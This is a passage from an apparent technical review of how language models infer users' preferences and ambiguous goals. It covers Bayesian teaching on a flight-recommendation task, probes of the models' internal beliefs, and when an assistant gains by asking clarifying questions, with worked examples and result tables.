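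When the examples came from a single person or source, the effect of instruction tuning on calibration depended on the model family. The instruction-tuned versions of Gemma and Qwen were worse calibrated than their base models on all five tasks. For Gemma, the calibration error on individuals' answers to a values survey rose from 0.015 to 0.223. But instruction-tuned Llama was better calibrated than its base model on four of the five tasks. Sorensen and colleagues suggest possible reasons why instruction-tuned models adapt poorly to examples, including very strong priors, too much training on tasks with a single right answer, and overfitting to benchmarks.

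To limit the shift in defaults, Dierking and colleagues propose choosing a target mix of perspectives and penalising the model for departing from it. Ideally, the model's odds then become a weighted geometric average of the odds from reward training and the target odds. With equal weights, odds of 19 to 1 and a target of 7 to 3 give about 6.7 to 1, or 87%. In a preliminary test with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the method moved the mix towards its target while another trait earned more reward. A target mix makes more sense for opinions than for actions. An assistant that deleted files for a random 70% of users would serve them badly, because it needs to find out what each user wants.

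### Whether a model has one posterior over goals

A model that deletes files in 95% of cases may have a 95% prior that the user wants them deleted. It may instead have a 70% prior and a preference for deletion, learned from reward, that multiplies the odds by eight. Both give the same responses, so the responses alone do not reveal the model's prior about what users want.

Rewards are ambiguous too. *Notes on the Reward Representation of Posterior Updates* (Ortega, 2026) studies the special case in which a change in behaviour is exactly a Bayesian update. The update then determines how much better one action is than another in a given context, but not the absolute reward of either. Adding ten points to every option for one folder would not change any choices, so the choices could not show whether the user is better off with that folder than with another.

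The goals themselves can also be divided in different ways. Some users who want temporary files deleted need disk space, and others only dislike the clutter. If both groups would write the same messages, a model's predictions are the same however it splits the probability of "delete" between these goals. The groups would respond differently only if the assistant did something that satisfied one and not the other, such as hiding the files without deleting them. If the training documents contain no such moments, next-token training does not reward a model for distinguishing the two goals. Similarly, "Actually, just sort them" might mean that the user's goal has changed or that the first message expressed it badly, and a model could predict the text equally well under either description.

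For exchangeable data, de Finetti's approach avoids the problem by replacing the hidden goal with the long-run pattern of what the user would write. Ye and Namkoong prefer this kind of pattern because they consider a latent mental state ill-defined. But a posterior over this pattern is a posterior over goals only to the extent that different goals lead to different text.

A claim about "the model's posterior over goals" is incomplete without a list of possible goals and a description of how users with each goal would behave differently. Experiments on preference inference define both. For example, in the flight-recommendation task, a user's goal is a set of weights that determines which flight the user prefers. The goal behind "Clean up this folder" has no such definition until someone decides which later messages or choices would mean the user wanted files deleted.

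## Inferring a user's preferences from their choices

An assistant that books several flights for the same person can learn their preferences without asking, because each choice is evidence of how they weigh price against time. Qiu, Sha and colleagues turned this situation into a test with an exact Bayesian answer in *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026). An early version, the 2024 workshop paper *Can Language Models Perform Implicit Bayesian Inference Over User Preference States?*, covered only Google's Gemma 2 models.

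The test uses 624 simulated users. Each user has a weight of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1 for each of four flight features: departure time, duration, number of stops and price. A weight of −1 means a strong preference for low values, and 1 means a strong preference for high ones. That makes 625 combinations, but the researchers leave out the user who is indifferent to all four features.

In each of five rounds, the model recommends one of three flights and then learns which one the user chose. The user always chooses the flight with the highest score, which is calculated by multiplying each feature, on a scale from 0 to 1, by the user's weight for it and adding the results. After every round, the researchers measure the model's accuracy on 100 new sets of three flights without telling it the answers. Random guessing would be 33% accurate.

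### One exact update

The reference Bayesian model, called the Bayesian Assistant, starts by treating all 624 users as equally probable. After each choice, it drops every user who would have chosen differently and shares the probability equally among the rest:

$$p(\theta\mid\text{choices})\;\propto\;p(\theta)\prod_{i}\mathbf 1\big[\text{choice}_i\text{ scores highest under }\theta\big]$$

Here θ is a list of weights, and the bracket equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The assistant then averages the weights over the remaining users and recommends the flight that scores highest under the averaged weights.

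A smaller version with only price and duration has 24 possible users. Suppose the real user's weights are −1 for price and −0.5 for duration.

| Round | Flight | Price | Duration | Score under the assistant's average weights | Score under the user's weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0 | −0.50 |
| 1 | B | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | −0.95 |
| 1 | C | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 | −0.60 |
| 2 | D | 0.3 | 0.1 | −0.10 | −0.35 |
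| 2 | E | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.35 | −0.65 |
| 2 | F | 0.6 | 0.5 | −0.05 | −0.85 |

In the first round the average weights are zero, so the assistant can only guess. The user chooses A, which is cheap and slow. Ten of the 24 possible users would choose A, some because they like low prices and some because they like long flights. Their average weights are −0.5 for price and 0.5 for duration, so the assistant recommends E in the second round. Nine of the ten would choose E. The actual user chooses D, as only one of the ten would, and this determines the weights exactly.

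With four features, more possible users remain after each choice. The assistant's accuracy is 58% after one round and 81% after five. The assistant maximises the user's expected score, which is slightly different from maximising accuracy, so these figures may not be the upper bound that Qiu and colleagues take them to be. If 60% of the remaining users slightly prefer one flight and 40% strongly prefer another, the assistant may recommend the second, although the first would match the user's choice more often.

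### How language models and people did

| Assistant | Accuracy after one round | Accuracy after five rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 37% | 37% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 37% | 40% |
| Llama 3 8B | 36% | 38% |
| Llama 3 70B | 45% | 58% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 37% | 37% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 42% | 49% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 40% | 42% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | 51% |
| People | 39% | 47% |
| Bayesian Assistant | 58% | 81% |

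In the human experiment, 720 people each played the assistant for one simulated user from a subset of 48. They improved more than most of the models but stayed far below the exact calculation. In one example, the user cared most about leaving early, yet many participants picked the cheapest flight. According to *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians* (van Steenkiste and Linzen, 2026), language models also often treat every user as wanting the cheapest option.

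The newest of these models, GPT-4.1 Mini, came out in April 2025, and none of them is a reasoning model. The newer reasoning models that Filbry and colleagues tested made almost exact updates when the prompt supplied the prior and the likelihoods, so current models may well do better on the flight task too.

Qiu and colleagues tried several ways to raise Gemma 2 9B's score. Asking for step-by-step reasoning gave 39%, describing the flights in numbers gave 36%, and playing 30 rounds instead of five left it at 37%. They also put the Bayesian Assistant's exact posterior into the prompt, so Gemma no longer had to infer anything, but it still scored only 38%.

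Gemma's score of 37% is poor evidence of how well it infers preferences, because it could not act on them even when the prompt stated them. To test inference separately, the researchers asked Gemma to rate the user's preference for each feature from 1 to 5, then calculated the best flight from its ratings. This raised accuracy to 48%, so Gemma had inferred something about the user that its own recommendations did not reflect.

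*BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap with film ratings. Seven Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models had to work out which of four types of viewer had given a series of ratings and predict that viewer's rating of another film. Larger models identified the type more accurately but did not reliably make better predictions.

### Training on educated guesses

To improve the recommendations, Qiu and colleagues fine-tuned three of the smaller models on 6,240 five-round conversations, ten for each simulated user. They compared two kinds of training data. In oracle teaching, the assistant in the conversation always recommends the user's actual choice. In Bayesian teaching, it recommends the Bayesian Assistant's best guess, which is often wrong in the early rounds.

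The researchers then tested the models on two tasks that were not in the training. One was choosing hotels, described by distance, price, rating and amenities. The other was shopping for real products, where users had goals such as a machine-washable shirt in size XL. The table gives accuracy after five rounds.

| Model | Training | Flights | Hotels | Shopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | None | 37% | 37% | 54% |
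| | True choices | 61% | 53% | 61% |
| | Bayesian guesses | 76% | 66% | 73% |
| Llama 3 8B | None | 38% | 41% | 59% |
| | True choices | 62% | 56% | 63% |
| | Bayesian guesses | 75% | 65% | 70% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | None | 37% | 36% | 43% |
| | True choices | 53% | 48% | 66% |
| | Bayesian guesses | 68% | 59% | 69% |

Models trained on the guesses did better than models trained on the right answers in every row, although the difference for Qwen on shopping was not statistically significant. On flights, the models trained on the guesses agreed with the Bayesian Assistant about 80% of the time.

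The hotel result is modest evidence of a general skill, because hotels, like flights, had four features and the conversations had the same form. Shopping is a better test because the products had long descriptions and no fixed list of features, so nobody could write down an exact Bayesian answer for the models to imitate. Training directly on shopping conversations gave 81% to 84%, and the flight training closed roughly two thirds of the gap to that level for Gemma and Qwen and slightly under half for Llama. Some of that gain could come from simply learning to use feedback in this kind of conversation, which would also explain why training on true choices helped.

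The two-feature example suggests why a wrong guess can teach a model better than the right answer. After the user takes flight A, the evidence favors E. Bayesian teaching therefore shows the model E, which it can infer from the prompt, while oracle teaching shows it D, which it could not have predicted from the conversation so far.

Over many users, the true choices would carry the same information. After that first round, nine users in ten would take E and one would take D, so a model that minimised log loss on unlimited data would learn to give E a probability of 0.9 and would still recommend E. The Bayesian guesses remove the sampling noise, so the model needs fewer training examples. Averaged over the five rounds, roughly 40% of the assistant's guesses differ from the user's choice, so oracle teaching has a lot of noise to average out. But Qiu and colleagues report that more training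 examples brought no significant improvement, which counts somewhat against this explanation.

They used Gemma to test two other explanations for why training on the Bayesian Assistant's answers works better than training on true choices. The first was that wrong answers of any kind prevent overfitting. A copy trained on true choices, with 40% of them replaced by random wrong flights, reached only 45% accuracy. The second was that the Assistant had the right prior, since the simulated users were equally common. When the Assistant's prior came from Gemma's own expectations, the model trained on its answers reached 71%, and with the opposite of that prior it reached 66%. Both are below the 76% from the correct prior but above the 61% from true choices, so most of the benefit seems to come from the Assistant's updating.

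Training also made Gemma respond to how informative a choice was. A choice is more informative the more it raises the log-probability of the user's true weights under the exact calculation. In the two-feature example, the first choice raises this log-probability by log 2.4, or 0.88, and the second by log 10, or 2.30. The Bayesian Assistant was almost perfect when all choices were informative. Untrained Gemma did equally badly whatever the choices were. The copy trained on Bayesian guesses improved with more informative choices up to a point, then levelled off below the exact calculation.

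A model's recommendations could be more or less accurate than its stated beliefs about the user's preferences. After Bayesian teaching, Qwen recommended the right flight 68% of the time, but flights calculated from its own ratings of the user's preferences were right only 36% of the time. When the researchers trained Gemma only to state the Bayesian Assistant's estimate of the preferences, flights calculated from its stated beliefs were right 79% of the time, while its direct recommendations were right 55% of the time.

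### Whether the trained model has Bayesian beliefs

A model could learn to imitate the Bayesian Assistant's recommendations without representing any distribution over preferences. Tsvilodub and colleagues tested for this in the two trained copies of Gemma, with four requirements that become harder to meet:

1. The model's recommendations match the Bayesian Assistant's.
2. Its activations contain the beliefs that Bayes' rule prescribes.
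3. Its recommendations depend on those beliefs.
4. It turns the beliefs into a choice by comparing expected scores.

The copy trained on Bayesian guesses came closer to meeting the first requirement, with 84% agreement compared with 69% for the other copy. Untrained Gemma was near chance. The Bayesian-trained copy also made more sensible mistakes. When it disagreed with the Bayesian Assistant, it gave an average of 52% of its probability to the assistant's second choice and 17% to the third, while the other copy gave them 48% and 26%.

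The researchers then shuffled the first four rounds. Order should not matter, because the user's weights are fixed, and shuffling did not significantly change either copy's accuracy. Replacing one of the user's choices with a random one had no significant effect either, but replacing three lowered accuracy for both copies. On average, both copies responded as they should, although the new order may still have changed individual recommendations.

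For the second requirement, Tsvilodub and colleagues trained linear probes to read the distribution over each weight from the model's activations before the last round. They then measured the KL divergence between the probes' distributions and the Bayesian Assistant's. It was 0.25 for the copy trained on Bayesian guesses and 0.40 for the copy trained on true choices, compared with about 0.66 for a probe that gave all five possible weights equal probability. The distributions became readable between layers 15 and 25, around the middle of the network. In Gemma without either kind of training, the probes recovered almost nothing.

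That last result is slightly odd, because untrained Gemma's ratings led to the right flight 48% of the time, well above chance. Perhaps the model estimates the user's preferences only when asked to, and not while recommending flights. A linear probe can also miss information that the model stores nonlinearly.

Tsvilodub and colleagues say that the beliefs respond adequately to noise, but the beliefs their probes read out from noisy choices were far too confident. The divergence was 0.58 when three choices were random, and it fell to 0.06 only after they raised every probability to the power 0.2 and rescaled, which turns a 90–10 split into about 61–39. They suspect the probes are at fault, which they had trained on data without noise.

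More accurate beliefs also did not predict better choices. Across individual cases, error in the beliefs decoded by the probes had no detectable relation to error in the model's probabilities for the three flights. A probe trained to read those flight probabilities directly did predict the model's subsequent choices well. Tsvilodub and colleagues point out that this does not make the beliefs irrelevant, since a model can choose wrongly despite perfect beliefs when two flights are nearly tied, or correctly despite poor ones when one flight is best for almost everybody.

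### Changing the beliefs inside the model

Testing whether the model uses its beliefs requires changing them. For each feature, Tsvilodub and colleagues averaged the activations from the 500 training examples with the strongest belief that the user liked high values, and did the same for low values. They then blended one of these averages equally with the model's activations across 33 tokens after the user's fourth choice, in eight layers. If the model uses the belief, its recommendation should change in exactly the cases where the Bayesian Assistant's would.

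The score averages the results for cases where the recommendation should change and cases where it should not, so a model that never changed its recommendation would get 0.5. The copy trained on Bayesian guesses scored 0.77. Inserting a random vector of the same size hardly affected it, so the content of the inserted belief mattered. When the copy failed, it usually kept its old recommendation rather than switching to a wrong one. Changing a single layer or only a few tokens had little effect, which suggests that the belief is spread over much of the network.

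The copy trained on true choices scored about 0.53, and Tsvilodub and colleagues conclude that it does not use the beliefs it holds. But they had chosen the layers, the number of tokens and the strength of the mixture to suit the other copy, and different settings might have worked better for this one.

Swapping beliefs between the copies gives a fairer comparison of the beliefs' quality. The score of the copy trained on true choices rose to 0.61 when it was given the Bayes-trained copy's beliefs. The Bayes-trained copy's score fell from 0.77 to 0.61 when it was given the other copy's beliefs. The Bayes-trained copy's better beliefs therefore explain only part of its advantage.

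For the fourth requirement, the researchers applied the Bayesian Assistant's rule for choosing flights to the beliefs read out by the probes. For the copy trained on Bayesian guesses, this matched the exact recommendation 86% of the time, only two points more often than the copy's own choices did. For the copy trained on true choices, it raised the match rate by nine points to 78%. Tsvilodub and colleagues therefore say the first copy is as Bayesian as its beliefs allow.

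This description fits Llama 3.1 8B, where the gains were three and ten points, but not Qwen 2.5 7B. The Qwen copy trained on Bayesian guesses gained seven points and the other copy gained six, and inserting beliefs into the Bayes-trained copy had almost no effect. Qwen is also the model whose stated beliefs did not improve after Bayesian teaching. It seems to have learned to recommend flights well in some way that neither the questions nor the interventions revealed.

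The experiments also hint at how Gemma arrives at its posterior. A program could update a running belief after each round, or it could look back over all the rounds at once when it needs to make a recommendation. Both methods give the same answer but need different information. Tsvilodub and colleagues blocked some of the attention between tokens so that only one method remained possible. Agreement with the Bayesian Assistant dropped from 84% to 68% when the model could only look back over all the rounds at once, and to 56% when it could only pass a belief from round to round. Neither method fully describes the model, but looking back is closer. This matters for monitoring an assistant's current belief about a user, because the model may not keep that belief up to date in any single place.

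### Real people and unknown priors

The flight task can have an exact answer because it fixes everything that is uncertain about a real user. Preferences never change, as stated in the prompt. Every choice depends only on four features, all 624 users are equally common, and no user picks a flight by mistake.

Qiu and colleagues relaxed some of these assumptions by recruiting 500 people as users. Each person first rated how much they cared about the four features, then chose a flight in each of five rounds. Although they were told to stick to their ratings, their choices matched the ratings only about 60% of the time. No assistant could have predicted such choices with high accuracy, and it is unclear whether the ratings or the choices better reflect what these people wanted.

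The untrained models did surprisingly well with these users from the start, but did not improve as they saw more choices. Most people like cheap flights, so a good prior predicts many of their choices. When the researchers limited the simulated users to preferences that the participants had reported, untrained Gemma's accuracy rose from 37% to around 60%. Such a prior is useful on average but does not help with unusual users. Untrained Gemma's accuracy fell by about ten points for each unit of distance between a simulated user's weights and its own prior. After Bayesian teaching, its accuracy no longer fell with distance.

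With real people, the trained models did better than the Bayesian Assistant. This happened because the assistant's likelihood was wrong for people, not because Bayes' rule failed. The assistant rules out every user who would have chosen differently, so one careless choice permanently eliminates the true weights. Gemma had learned to imitate the assistant only approximately, which made it less sensitive to such mistakes. Gemma also did better than the assistant with simulated users who made the wrong choice between 10% and 60% of the time.

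A better likelihood would allow for such slips. Arcanjo, Li and Stein (2026), in *Agentic-Priors*, use the standard one from economics, in which a user with weights β chooses option *j* with probability

$$p(j)=\frac{e^{\,x_j\cdot\beta}}{\sum_{l}e^{\,x_l\cdot\beta}}$$

where $x_j$ lists the features of option *j*. Take a traveller who would pay 30 francs to save an hour. A one-hour train for 20 francs costs them 50 francs in money and time, and a 40-minute drive for 35 francs costs them 55. If each franc has a weight of 0.1, they take the train with probability 0.62 instead of with certainty.

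Arcanjo and colleagues build the prior by asking a language model questions such as how much a given traveller would pay to save an hour. They convert the answers into average weights, add a fixed amount of uncertainty and update the result with an ordinary Bayesian program. On seven datasets of choices about transport, cars, beer and credit cards, this prior predicted people's first choices 5 to 40 percentage points better than a prior with no information. Having the language model predict from past choices in its prompt was up to 18 points less accurate and never significantly better.

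The language model's general knowledge of what people want was valuable, but a separate program was at least as good at learning from the individual. When the researchers asked the language model for a plausible range for each quantity, it gave ranges that were too narrow, and they had to widen them about sixteenfold before the program could learn from a user's choices. Information about the individual, such as age and income, added little on most of the datasets.

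The most recent models still often fail to infer real preferences from everyday behaviour. *JARVIS-Bench* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) collected 28 to 44 days of activity logs from each of 42 people, along with each person's answers to 100 multiple-choice questions about their preferences. The researchers asked 54 models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Fable 5.1, to predict the answers. The best score from the full logs was 55.0%, compared with 25% for guessing. Adding a personal profile and a deliberately vague summary of the person's survey answers raised the best score to 73.2%.

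Those figures are hard to compare with the Bayesian Assistant's 81%, because nobody knows how well an ideal reasoner could do with the same logs. About half of the logged events were synthetic, written to fill gaps and reflect the participants' survey answers. A model that missed the clues in those synthetic events might do better or worse with a complete record of real behaviour.

Choices are also unusually clean evidence. Most users instead tell an assistant what they want in words, and people phrase things differently. Samanta and colleagues include a medical task in which "worst pain ever" may come from a patient in danger or from one who exaggerates, so the model has to infer how the patient talks as well as what illness they have. The models judged urgency less accurately when they took part in the conversation than when they only read the same evidence.

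A real assistant can ask the user questions, but the flight task doesn't allow this. The prompt tells the model to use its best judgement and not to say that it needs more information, so it must recommend a flight even in the first round, when even the Bayesian Assistant hasn't seen any of the user's choices. *Value of Information* (2026) reuses the flight task to study when an assistant should ask the user a question first.

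## Asking or acting when a request is ambiguous

Suppose a user writes on a Monday, "Buy me a ticket to Leeds for next Friday." Some people mean the Friday four days away, and others mean the Friday of the following week. An assistant can buy a ticket for the likelier date, hold seats on both trains, or ask. The best option depends on how likely each reading is, how much harm a wrong ticket would do, and how much trouble a question would cause.

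Vague requests are common. *On Overcoming Miscalibrated Conversational Priors in LLM-based Chatbots* (2024) classified 600 chatbot queries and found more than 23% of them severely underspecified.

### What a question is worth

Suppose a ticket for the right day is worth 10 points and a ticket for the wrong day is worth −10. Holding a seat on both days is worth 7 whichever day the user meant, because the user still has to choose. Asking the user subtracts 2 points but reveals the right day. The table gives the expected score of each option for two probabilities of the more likely day.

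| Option | Likelier date at 70% | Likelier date at 95% |
|---|---|---|
| Buy for the likelier date | 4 | 9 |
| Hold seats on both trains | 7 | 7 |
| Ask, then buy | 8 | 8 |

The value of a question is the expected gain from its answer. Let *b*(θ) be the probability of intent θ, and let *U*(θ, *a*) be the usefulness of action *a* to a user with that intent. The best the assistant can do without asking is

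$$V(b)=\max_a \sum_\theta b(\theta)\,U(\theta,a)$$

If $b_y$ is the assistant's belief after hearing answer *y* to question *q*, and *c* is the cost of asking, then the net value of the question is

$$\text{net value}(q)=\sum_y p(y\mid q)\,V(b_y)\;-\;V(b)\;-\;c$$

At 70%, the best action without asking is to hold both seats, so the net value of asking is 10 − 7 − 2 = 1 and the assistant should ask. At 95%, the net value of asking is 10 − 9 − 2 = −1, so the assistant should buy without asking.

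Now suppose the correct probability is 70% but the assistant uses 95%, like the model with the wrong prior in the folder example. It buys the ticket without asking because it calculates an expected score of 9. Its actual average is 4, half of what it would score by asking, and 30% of users get a ticket for the wrong day. More careful calculation cannot reveal the error, because the assistant uses the same wrong probability to estimate the value of asking.

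Some errors in the probability don't change the decision. Buying beats asking only above 90%, so an assistant that believed 85% would still ask. The threshold also rises with the penalty for a wrong ticket. If the penalty were 50 points, the assistant should ask unless it was about 97% sure. *Foundation Models for Logistics* (2025) describes a system that asks the user when its calibrated probability of having the right goal falls below a fixed threshold. Such a threshold needs adjusting for each kind of task.

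A question can also be worthless even when the assistant is very uncertain. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) points out that the answer has no positive informational value if it would not change the assistant's beliefs, its permissions, or the value of its later actions, though asking may still be polite.

Hedging becomes the best option when asking is disruptive. If the user is in a meeting and an interruption loses 4 points, asking is worth 6 and holding both seats is worth 7. For written answers, *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* trains models to hedge by listing each reading with its own answer. The training rewards covering the valid readings of ambiguous requests and penalises inventing alternatives for clear ones. This saves a turn of conversation but gives the user more to read, and it doesn't help with an action that cannot be undone.

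### Whether models ask when they are unsure

In *When Contextual Inference Fails*, Bila, Naszádi and colleagues (2026) tested the choice between acting and asking with a block-building game. Each of two speakers gives 20 instructions, 12 of which omit a colour or a number. The obvious response is to copy the last structure built, which is always right for one speaker, Pia, but right only 4 times in 12 for the other, Lisa. A correct structure earns 10 points, a wrong one loses 10 and asking a question loses 5, so asking gives a higher expected score when the chance of guessing right is below 75%. A player who knew the speakers would ask about all of Lisa's vague instructions and none of Pia's.

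In the first version, the models couldn't ask questions and rated their certainty from 1 to 4. On vague instructions, GPT-5.1's average rating was 0.6 points lower for Lisa than for Pia, Gemini 2.5 Pro's was 0.28 lower, and Claude Opus 4.5's was 0.1 lower. The next table shows the results when the models could ask. The scores in its last column follow from the payoffs.

| Model | Questions to Pia | Questions to Lisa | Accuracy | Approximate score |
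|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.25 | 0.00 | 73.1% | 184 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 11.75 | 12.00 | 85.6% | 166 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8.50 | 9.50 | 89.4% | 225 |

GPT-5.1 was the most sensitive to the difference between the speakers, but it asked almost no questions. Gemini asked about nearly every vague instruction, even Pia's. It was more accurate than GPT-5.1, but it lost more points by asking than it gained from the extra accuracy. A player who always took the obvious reading and never asked would have scored 240, more than any of the three models. A player who used questions perfectly would have scored 340, although a real player first has to learn which speaker is unreliable.

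Other studies also find that models do not act on their uncertainty. *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) reports that models can label a question as ambiguous when asked to judge it, but otherwise they simply answer it 80% to 95% of the time. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026), when the penalty for wrong answers increased, models' stated confidence stayed about as well calibrated, but they did not abstain more often. A model that estimates its uncertainty accurately must therefore also use that estimate when deciding whether to answer.

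### A system that calculates the value of asking

Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues built REVOIR to do this calculation explicitly. On a question-answering task, each turn goes as follows:

1. A language model proposes five intents the user might have, given the conversation so far.
2. The model scores how consistent each intent is with the conversation, from 0 to 10. The program rescales the scores so that they sum to 1.
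3. The model drafts an answer and five possible questions.
4. For each question, the model simulates the user's reply under every intent. It then revises the weights, drafts a new answer and estimates how well that answer would serve the user.
5. The program asks the best question if its expected benefit, minus its cost, exceeds the value of answering now.

The penalty depends on how many words the user has to read and write. Messages within a word budget have no penalty, which then rises to 1 at twice the budget.

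The weights are only a rough substitute for a posterior. A consistency score doesn't necessarily reflect how common an intent is, so a rare reading that fits the words perfectly may score as highly as a common one. Rescaling can also keep the top weight low even when one intent scores far above the rest. If one intent scores 10 and the other four score 1, dividing by the total gives the first a weight of only 0.71. On the question-answering task, the program also recalculates all the weights from scratch after each message, instead of multiplying the old weights by a new likelihood as in Bayes' rule.

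An alternative is to use the language model's own log-probabilities. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues avoid these because they are sensitive to typos and text length, but report no experiment testing this. Length can have a large effect. If each token has a probability of about 0.5, ten extra tokens make a description about 1,000 times less probable, so an intent would get a much smaller prior just because the model described it at length. Bila and colleagues cite earlier studies in which log-probabilities matched people's clarification behaviour poorly unless the task was restricted to a few multiple-choice options.

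The table gives results for Llama-3.1-8B on ambiguous factual questions. GPT-4o-mini both simulated the user and scored the final answer from 0 to 1.

| Method | Questions asked | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | 0 | 0.495 |
| Reason, then ask or answer | 3.8 | 0.541 |
| Ask until uncertainty is low | 3.9 | 0.522 |
| Maximise information, best setting | 5.3 | 0.540 |
| REVOIR, smallest word budget | 1.9 | 0.537 |
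| REVOIR, largest word budget | 5.6 | 0.553 |
| Reason 20 times and vote | 5.6 | 0.564 |
| Model shown the right answer | 0 | 0.619 |

REVOIR asked about two questions and closed a third of the gap between answering directly and knowing the right answer. Its main advantage is that it asks fewer questions. Voting over 20 attempts scored slightly higher but used far more computation.

REVOIR also accounts for corrections. If the user could cancel a wrong train ticket free of charge and lost only 2 points for the trouble of correcting it, buying first would be worth 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 8 = 9.4, more than the 8 from asking. When the simulated users could correct answers, REVOIR with Llama-3.1-8B reached a score of 0.57 with 3.6 questions and corrections per conversation. The version that maximises information reached 0.58 but took 6.9.

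In the second test, REVOIR planned household tasks for users with hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk. Without examples, it satisfied 49.5% of new users' preferences. With examples of other users' preferences in the prompt, it satisfied 56.0%. A model fine-tuned to ask questions satisfied 44% and asked roughly five times as many questions. The improvement from the examples suggests that a better prior over what people want helps even when the assistant can ask.

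More reasoning did not produce better decisions about whether to ask. When GPT-5.4-mini relied on its own reasoning instead of REVOIR, it asked very few questions at reasoning settings above "low". Nguyen-Hien and colleagues suggest that it used the extra reasoning to compose a better answer.

### Earlier ways of choosing questions

REVOIR's predecessors chose questions by how much they would reduce uncertainty. In *Active Preference Inference using Language Models and Probabilistic Reasoning* (Piriyakulkij, Kuleshov and Ellis, 2023), a simulated shopper wants one of ten products, all equally likely at first. GPT-4 suggests eight yes-or-no questions and scores whether each possible answer fits each product as 0 or 1. The program then asks the question that it expects to leave the least entropy. A question that splits the ten products five and five provides one bit, while one that splits them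 nine and one provides 0.47 bits. This method did better after three questions than ordinary prompting did after four. But a single mistaken 0 can permanently rule out the right product, as a careless choice could for the Bayesian Assistant.

*Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models* (Handa, Gal and colleagues, 2024) divided the work of learning a reader's preferences between two programs. GPT-4 named ten features of news articles that might matter to the reader and turned proposed comparisons into readable questions. A separate Bayesian model tracked how much the reader cared about each feature and chose the most informative comparison. In tests with about 40 people per method, the Bayesian model predicted people's choices of articles better than GPT-4 did from the same questions and answers. However, open-ended questions written by GPT-4 did far better than any of the pairwise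 comparisons, so the system's explicit but approximate Bayesian updating did not make up for the limits of pairwise questions.

Reducing uncertainty is also the wrong aim when some facts about the user don't affect the outcome. Like REVOIR, *Value of Information* therefore weighs each question by its effect on the final decision, but it has the language model state probabilities over a given list of possibilities. This method matched or beat the best manually tuned alternatives in 18 of 20 settings.

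In one exception, a guessing game played with Gemini 2.5 Flash at the highest penalty per question, the method scored −0.96, while never asking scored 0. If its calculation were correct, the method would not ask questions that lose points on average, so the model probably overestimated what it would learn.

### Uncertainty about the goal and about the answer

Asking the user helps only if the user has the missing information. *What Is a Clarification?* (Tang, Tomov and colleagues, 2026) uses the example "Who voiced the snake in The Jungle Book?" The answer is Sterling Holloway for the 1967 film and Scarlett Johansson for the 2016 film. A model may be unsure which film the user means, who voiced the snake in it, or both.

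*Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) gives a formula for separating the two. If *Y* is the answer, *C* the clarification and *H* the entropy, then

$$\underbrace{H(Y)}_{\text{total}}=\underbrace{H(Y)-H(Y\mid C)}_{\text{due to the unclear goal}}+\underbrace{H(Y\mid C)}_{\text{remaining after clarification}}$$

Suppose both films are equally probable. The model knows the 2016 answer but is split evenly between two actors for 1967. Its answers then have probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, which gives an entropy of 1.5 bits. Learning which film the user means removes 1 bit. The remaining half bit comes from the model's ignorance about the 1967 film, which we cannot expect the user to resolve.

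In *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (2025), clarification reduced uncertainty by 28% to 67% for questions labelled ambiguous, depending on the model and dataset. It reduced uncertainty least for questions where the model lacked knowledge. *Disentangling Ambiguity from Instability in Large Language Models* (2026) separates uncertainty about the goal from uncertainty about the answer by generating several readings of a database query and several answers to each. It measures the first by how much the readings differ, and the second by how much the answers to a single reading differ.

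*Clarify, Abstain or Answer?* (Baan, Aziz and colleagues, 2026) measures how often models answer the wrong reading of a question and how often they are wrong on every reading. The study gave models 1,832 real search questions, 58.5% of them ambiguous, and picked one intended reading of each at random. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered the intended reading correctly for 59.1% of questions and at least one valid reading correctly for 75.6%. So it gave a correct answer to an unintended reading for about 16.5% of questions, and was wrong on every reading for about 24.4%. Stating the intended reading in the question raised Gemini's accuracy to 68.7%, but raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy only from 33.1% to 33.7%, probably because Qwen3-8B often lacked the knowledge to answer.

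Baan and colleagues then showed each model ten of its own sampled answers and let it answer, ask or abstain. Gemini's accuracy on the questions it did not abstain from rose to between 68% and 70%. The models still had trouble telling when to ask from when to abstain.

Sampling answers can also miss an ambiguity completely. A model that can answer only for the 2016 film will output "Scarlett Johansson" every time and appear certain. Tang and colleagues therefore distinguish the readings a question allows from those a model can answer. Larger models could answer more of the readings, but even the strongest fell well short of answering them all.

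### Whether models' readings match what people meant

The ticket example calls for comparing the probability a model gives to each reading of a request with the share of users who meant that reading. Few studies from 2025 and 2026 do this, and most of the evidence covers only part of the comparison.

The usual measure is calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy. The ticket assistant that is 95% confident but right 70% of the time has an error of 0.25. The Brier score is the average squared difference between confidence and outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the guess is right and 0 if not. This assistant's score is 0.27, and it would be 0.21 if its confidence were 70%. As *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) explains, the Brier score is also lower when an assistant can tell easy cases from hard ones and adjusts its confidence to match.

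Both measures usually score only the model's top guess, which can hide serious errors. Suppose 60% of users mean A and 40% mean C, but a model assigns 60% to A, 40% to B and 0% to C. Scoring only A would show perfect calibration, even though the model has ruled out what 40% of users want.

*Value of Information* could check calibration only for the models' top guesses because its tasks had no known distribution of intents. The models were reasonably calibrated when guessing an animal and less so when diagnosing a disease, but neither task involves interpreting an ordinary request. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026) measures calibration error and the Brier score on commands with 60 possible labels, such as an alarm query. It scores confidence in a single predicted label, so it does not test how a model divides probability between readings.

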